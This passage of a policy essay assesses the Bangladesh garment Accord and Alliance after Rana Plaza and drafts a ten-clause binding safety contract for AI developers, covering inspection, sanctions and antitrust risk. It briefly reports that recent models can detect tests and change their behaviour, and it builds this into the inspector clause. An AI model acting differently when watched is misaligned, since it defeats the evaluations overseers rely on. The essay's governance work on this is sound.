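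Unions made some progress and then stalled. By January 2018, 440 garment factories had unions, up from fewer than 100 before Rana Plaza. About half of those unions had registered between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, when foreign pressure was strongest. The government then began rejecting more applications, and the law still required 30% of a factory's workers to join before a union could register. After protests in Ashulia in December 2016, about 1,600 workers lost their jobs and police arrested 34 trade unionists.

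An index that Anner cites shows violations of union rights rising by 12% between 2012 and 2015. The index draws on published reports, mostly from the ILO, so greater attention to Bangladesh could account for some of the rise. Even so, there is little sign that the Accord gave unions much more power inside factories, though it gave them half the votes on its steering committee.

Some workers lost their jobs when factories closed. Kabeer and colleagues cite a press estimate that about 400 factories had closed by 2014, affecting some 150,000 workers. Nobody knows how many closed because of safety demands. A survey of current garment factory workers will tend to miss those who lost their jobs and could not find another.

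These facts lend some support to Alamgir and Banerjee's argument, quoted by Kabeer and colleagues, that the Accord mainly benefited well-funded unions and campaign groups in rich countries, along with brands that used it to look responsible. The argument is largely right about the brands, whose reputations improved while factory owners paid for most of the repairs. None of the 109 factory managers interviewed for the wider project behind the workers' survey had received help carrying out their repair plans.

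Two newer studies suggest that owners gained little in return. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 firms in the programmes with 143 others and found that workers became more productive but profits and access to markets did not improve. Brands may have taken some of the productivity gain through lower prices. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) found, in preliminary results, that factories that complied made less progress towards higher-quality products but adopted more technology to cut costs and monitor production.

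The critique is much less persuasive about workers. Foreign unions did gain influence, but garment workers gained buildings where they were less likely to die, and safety was among their top stated concerns.

### Both programmes against ordinary auditing

Both programmes very likely did more for safety than ordinary social audits. Brands were auditing factories throughout the period of the seven large disasters, and auditors had visited two of the factories in Rana Plaza. The disasters stopped after engineers began inspecting the buildings and brands began insisting on repairs.

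Other things changed at the same time. For example, brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors, and some owners moved production out of crowded city buildings. But the programmes encouraged these changes too. According to Anner, the number of Accord factories in mixed-use buildings, like Rana Plaza, fell from 155 to 79 between 2014 and 2018.

The claim that the binding programme did better for workers is weaker for pay and treatment by managers, which the programmes were not mainly designed to improve. The claim also rests on comparing well-funded engineering inspections with cheap general audits, so a brand that spent as much on its own engineers, and stopped buying from factories that ignored them, might have done nearly as well.

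### The Accord against the Alliance

The Accord was probably better for workers overall, but no study of injuries, wages or conditions shows this. The Accord published more and was stricter about what counted as a finished repair. The Alliance ran a busier helpline and was quicker to pay workers whose factories had closed. By 2018 the two programmes reported similar repair rates.

The difference is clearer after 2018. The Alliance closed, and Nirapon, which took over some of its work, left Bangladesh in 2021, as Ahsan and Iqbal report. The Accord's successor still inspects more than 1,700 factories. Workers gain a lot from a programme that lasts, because buildings deteriorate and owners add machines and floors.

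The contract may have helped the Accord last, because it gave the unions something to renew and defend. But it did not protect the Accord from the courts, which also barred Nirapon from carrying out inspections and training. The Accord's inspections survived partly because factory owners got a share of control.

The Alliance's closure also allows a better comparison of the programmes than was possible while both were running. Researchers could follow factories that had been only in the Alliance and similar ones that had been only in the Accord, and count injuries, blocked exits and unapproved building work before and after 2018. If conditions worsened only at the former Alliance factories, that would be good evidence for the Accord, though the difference might be due as much to the Accord lasting longer as to its being binding.

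### Whether enforceability was the cause

The claim that the Accord worked because it was legally enforceable has the least support of the three. Anner credits the binding contract, but also the unions' part in negotiating it, the duties it placed on both buyers and suppliers, and its transparency. The Accord's brands accepted all of these together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

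The other two programmes suggest that legal force was neither necessary nor sufficient for repairs. The Alliance got its factories to make most of their repairs even though no union could take its members to arbitration. The government had legal authority, yet its programme had the worst results. Ahsan and Iqbal attribute the success of both brand programmes largely to the threat of lost orders. Similarly, when workers in the 2017 survey were asked for the main reasons their factory had changed, 88% mentioned pressure from buyers and 0.4% mentioned unions.

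The contract may still have mattered. Workers would hardly notice a union's legal rights against a brand in Europe, because they felt only the brand's pressure on their employer, but the contract could have affected how long and how hard the brand pressed. It also kept H&M from withdrawing its suppliers' repair records when campaigners used them against the company. And if the Alliance improved because the Accord made it look bad, some of the Alliance's success is indirect evidence for the binding model.

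Enforceability probably did more to keep brands involved than to get the first fire doors installed. In 2013, more than a thousand people had just died in a building that housed the brands' suppliers, and most brands needed little legal pressure to start.

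## Drafting a binding agreement for AI developers

If the Accord's contract mattered most after public attention to Rana Plaza faded, an AI agreement should make promises hard to drop later. Developers could borrow much of the Accord's structure but would need to adapt its text, because the two industries differ.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The garment brands promised to police safety in factories owned by other companies. If an engineer condemned a building, a brand could move its order elsewhere and lose fairly little. An AI developer whose model fails an inspection might lose its most valuable product, so it has a much stronger reason than a brand did to dispute the finding or hide evidence.

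The Accord also followed a disaster with visible victims. *Emerging from the Tragedies in Bangladesh* (Claeson, 2015) recounts that before Rana Plaza collapsed, Gap's negotiators told the unions that taking on "legally binding commitments that don't exist right now" was "not possible". The collapse changed the minds of dozens of other companies, though not Gap's. AI has had no comparable disaster, but fear of one has already influenced some executives. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow down how fast they improve their models. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), though an endorsement commits them to much less than a signed contract would.

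Engineers have known for decades how to strengthen a weak column, but fixes for AI models are less reliable. A developer that finds its model can help someone build a biological weapon can train it to refuse, though users may get around this, and it may be impossible to tell whether the training worked. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem.

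A factory building stays much the same for years, while AI developers replace their models within months. The people at risk also differ. Those who died at Rana Plaza worked for the brands' suppliers, and unions could sign an agreement on behalf of workers like them. An AI model could harm someone who has never used it and lives in a country where its developer has no office.

### Ten clauses

In this draft, each developer signs its own copy of the same contract with a coalition of safety and consumer organisations ("the Coalition"). Where the draft uses the Accord's solutions, it takes them from the 2013 text unless a later version improved on them.

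The parties to the Accord were brands and unions, which had equal votes. The people AI puts at risk have no union, and most could not prove in advance that a broken promise would hurt them.

> *Parties.* The developer makes each promise in this agreement to the Coalition, which may enforce it without showing that anyone was harmed. Developers and the Coalition each choose three members of a steering committee, and these six choose a neutral chair.

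The Accord's standard was a national building code. AI developers have their own safety frameworks, whose thresholds differ between companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An inspector could turn these thresholds into a common list.

> *Standard.* The inspector publishes a list of dangerous abilities and the test results that count as reaching each one. If tests cannot rule out that a model has reached one, the developer shall treat the model as having reached it. The inspector reviews the list every six months, and may relax it only with the Coalition's consent.

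The Accord's committee appointed an independent inspector and could not interfere with the inspector's work. Few people are qualified to do similar work in AI, and many of them have worked for a developer. Even a good inspector may misjudge a model that behaves well only during tests.

> *Inspector.* The steering committee appoints the inspector for four years and may dismiss the inspector only for misconduct or incompetence. The inspector shall hold no shares in a developer. In each report, the inspector shall state how confident they are that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

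Garment brands had to make their suppliers let the engineers into the factories. AI developers worry about their trade secrets, but they have recently become more open to outside evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and that OpenAI has promised to match this. A contract would stop either company from withdrawing the offer after an embarrassing report.

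> *Access.* From the day a developer first uses a model internally, the inspector's staff shall have the same access to it as the developer's safety researchers. The inspector's staff shall not pass one developer's information to another.

The Accord published each report with the factory's repair plan. An equally detailed AI report might teach someone how to misuse the model.

> *Publication.* Within six weeks of an inspection, the inspector publishes the conclusion and names the developer and the model. The developer may ask the inspector to withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but not the conclusion.

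Each garment factory had a list of repairs with deadlines, which allowed extra time for major works. Someone inspecting an AI model cannot sensibly set a deadline for fixing a problem that nobody knows how to fix, but can restrict the model in the meantime.

> *Deadline.* The inspector sets a date for correcting each fault. If nobody knows how to correct it, or the developer misses the date, the developer shall limit the model to uses the inspector considers safe until the inspector confirms that the fault has been corrected.

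The Accord's brands stopped buying from factories that refused to make repairs. No single buyer has that power over an AI developer, so the contract needs a large payment and, if possible, help from the companies that supply computing power.

> *Sanction.* A developer that breaks this agreement shall stop using the model concerned and pay up to 20% of its annual revenue, as the arbitrator decides. Any cloud provider that has joined this agreement shall suspend the computing power it supplies for that model.

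Under the Accord, disputes went to the steering committee and then to arbitration. The first case took 17 months to settle, and even the 180 days that the current rules allow could be longer than a model stays at the frontier. Who can file also matters. Dunning found no arbitration mechanism in the Alliance's contract, but Claeson quotes a provision that let the Alliance's board take a member to arbitration. That provision was of little use because no union sat on the board and the maximum penalty was public expulsion.

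> *Dispute resolution.* If the steering committee has not resolved a complaint within 14 days, either side may take it to arbitration in The Hague under Dutch law. An emergency arbitrator shall decide within seven days whether the developer must hold the model back until the final award.

More than 200 brands shared the cost of the Accord, each paying in proportion to its production in Bangladesh. An AI programme might have five members, so it could lose a fifth or more of its budget if one stopped paying.

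> *Funding.* Each developer pays two years' fees in advance, in proportion to its revenue and without a cap. Part of the money goes into a legal fund that only the Coalition controls.

The Accord had a fixed five-year term, which is a very long time in AI. A developer will also want to know what would end a restriction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies could start with the conditions they already publish that a model must meet before release, and develop them into conditions sufficient to justify relaxing a limit.

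> *Exit.* This agreement lasts three years. A developer may leave earlier with twelve months' notice, but its duties continue for every model it trained before leaving. When imposing a restriction, the inspector publishes the conditions for lifting it.

The sanction clause would do little about open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so inspectors would have to examine these models before release.

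### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that the Coalition finds the breach, wins the case and collects the money.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and would earn an extra $1 billion in profit by releasing a model three months before its safety work is finished. If it had a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $3.3 billion, to deter it. These figures are invented, as are the costs of losing customers and computing power in the table.

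| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost at 30% | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| A settlement like the second Accord case | $2.3 million | $0.69 million | No |
| The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover | $600 million | $180 million | No |
| Losing a fifth of its customers for a year | $2 billion | $600 million | No |
| Losing half its computing power for six months | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
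| The draft's maximum of 20% of revenue | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |

The two smallest penalties would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, because the gain from breaking the agreement is hundreds of times larger. A fixed fine also becomes less of a deterrent as a company grows. The threat of losing customers would be enough to deter the developer if the chance of being caught rose above 50%, which is one reason to put inspectors inside the company.

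The $2.3 million settlement was small even for a clothing brand. At the Accord's average estimate of $250,000 per factory, repairs at the brand's 150 or more suppliers would have cost at least $37.5 million. But the brand did not owe all of that, and it also had a reputation to protect.

A developer might refuse to sign a contract that put a fifth of its revenue at risk. A court might also refuse to enforce it, since American courts generally reject contract penalties well above a reasonable estimate of the loss. Dutch law allows penalty clauses, although a judge can reduce an excessive one. The Coalition therefore has a good reason to choose Dutch law, as the later Accords did.

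Removing the gain would be better. If an emergency arbitrator can block a release, the developer does not get its extra three months of sales, and a much smaller penalty may be enough to make it comply. This matters especially if the developer believes it is close to building superintelligence, because it might then value a lead over its rivals so highly that no realistic fine would deter it.

The formula leaves out executives who care about safety for its own sake and staff who would resign over a broken promise. These people make compliance more likely, but the contract is mainly for cases where they are overruled.

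### When rivals may agree to hold back a model

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. These usually include agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to withhold new models looks a lot like one.

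In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four ways to organise such a pause.

| Type of pause | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
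| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, and one failure pauses the others | Uncertain, though a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Developers contract with each other | High, since a court might condemn it automatically |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Seven months later, Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

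A safety justification might not protect developers from antitrust liability. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a developer's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

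Consumers have already sued over the September statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four subscribers filed a class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They have no leaked documents and rely almost entirely on public statements.

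Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

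Much of this evidence seems weak, since someone can agree with an essay without agreeing to delay a product. OpenAI's policy chief may have given the plaintiffs stronger evidence by confirming that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though a signed contract would be stronger still.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable because a pause on terms set by the leading companies could protect their lead over smaller rivals.

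The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unsigned answers from antitrust experts. The most common view was that developers need no antitrust exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

Some of the tools already exist:

- A 1993 law guarantees the rule of reason to research joint ventures and standards bodies. If they notify the government, they can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks it would cover joint safety testing but perhaps not a pause, and suggests an amendment for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
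- The Justice Department can state in a "business review letter" how it would respond to a proposed agreement. The letter would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into the subject, so new guidelines could cover AI safety.

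European competition law is less reassuring. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin notes, and its informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers only sustainability standards.

Rival developers can therefore probably share safety tests and incident reports, as long as they don't discuss prices or release plans. They can all delay a product if a law requires it, but agreeing with each other to delay one voluntarily is dangerous under current American law, even if their motives are good.

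The draft reduces this risk because each developer signs with the Coalition and has to hold back only its own faulty model. But a court can still find an agreement between competitors if each signed with the same outsider on the understanding that the others would too. Two more sentences would help:

> *Competition.* This agreement does not require a developer to delay a model because a rival's model has failed an inspection. The steering committee shall not discuss prices, customers or release dates.

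### Waiting for enough rivals to sign

The competition clause is a problem because developers say they need their rivals to slow down too. According to Felstead, the Anthropic Institute wrote in a June 2026 essay that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A month later, Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

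OpenAI long ago made a related promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. But the charter gives no firm test of "close", and assisting a rival could raise antitrust problems.

None of these proposals is a binding deal between developers. They are mostly offers to act if someone else acts first, and the White House Accord leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

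That omission could be serious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate what audits like those in the White House Accord could achieve. In the model, if audits make safety research more productive, developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain. Competition still accounts for more than 90% of the gap between racing and coordinating. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that developers would race faster if the risk were lower.

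A minimum-signature clause can reassure a developer that it won't be slowing down alone. But too few parties may sign, as in 2012, when only two brands signed a memorandum that needed four. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that the idea can work. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, and it reached that minimum within 16 months. But governments, unlike AI developers, do not have to worry about antitrust law, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes.

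For AI, the minimum should apply only to the most costly duties:

> The clauses on access, publication and funding take effect when a developer signs. The duty to restrict a model takes effect once four of the five developers that spend the most on training have signed and the Justice Department has said it does not intend to challenge the agreement.

If the agreement takes effect once four out of five companies sign, no single company can block it by refusing. The inspector could also start work after the first signature, so the public would learn something even if no other company signed.

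This clause also carries antitrust risk, because a company that signs only if its rivals do gives a plaintiff evidence of a joint plan. The Justice Department's statement would reduce that risk but not remove it. A law imposing the same duty on all developers would be safer, and the contract could test the law's terms.

The clause can take effect without Chinese developers. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include developers in several countries, which makes sense for a long pause. But an agreement that required Chinese companies' signatures might never start. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised.

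A developer can also take a small step on its own. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic were six generations away from an extremely dangerous model, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the pauses would add 84 days at most. His criticism of the length is fair, but the promise gives an exact number of days, so an inspector could check it and other developers could match it without a joint agreement.

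### The case for staying voluntary

Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary promises let companies try different approaches, adopt the same practices across countries, and choose measures for their effect on safety rather than their legal risk. Supporters of such promises worry that a binding agreement would lock in a weak standard, discourage companies from signing, or encourage them to promise less.

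Frozen standards are a serious danger in a field where last year's test may be useless, but a binding agreement can provide for changing them. Rost reports that the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a plan of future updates, and that it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025. None of them used generative AI, so the approach has not yet been tried on anything like a frontier model. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging case. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and within three years they agreed to phase them out. Voluntary standards can also stay weak or become weaker.

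The worry that binding terms will deter companies from signing has better support in the garment industry's history, since so few brands would accept such terms before Rana Plaza. A voluntary text will usually attract more companies, but the number of signatories is a poor measure of success. Eight of the 20 companies in the Seoul commitments had failed to publish a framework by November 2025. An agreement under which four companies admit an inspector would be more valuable than one that 20 companies sign without publishing anything.

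Binding promises probably become vaguer when companies write them. OpenAI and Anthropic have already separated what the law can punish from what they merely intend. The draft deals with this by giving the inspector control of the standard, but that will make companies more reluctant to sign, a trade-off that cannot be avoided completely.

Voluntary programmes have had mixed results in other industries. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

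After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants and keeps most of its findings private. Many observers credit it with making the plants safer. But the programme is only partly voluntary, because the institute's ratings affect insurance premiums and a federal regulator can shut a plant down.

In Los Angeles in the 1990s, the US Department of Labor threatened to block shipments of clothes made in violation of wage law unless companies monitored their contractors. Claeson, a critic of voluntary codes, reports that the threat improved compliance somewhat, while monitoring alone had little effect. Most factories were still breaking the law, and 93% were breaking it more than a decade after the programme ended.

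None of these programmes tests a contract like the Accord in another industry, but they suggest that inspections need a credible and lasting threat of penalties behind them. Either a private contract or a regulator could provide that threat.

Some promises should stay voluntary. An arbitrator can decide whether a developer let an inspector in or released a model too early, but not whether it did enough research on how models reason. Developers could also try out a new test as a voluntary pledge for six months before the inspector adds it to the binding list.
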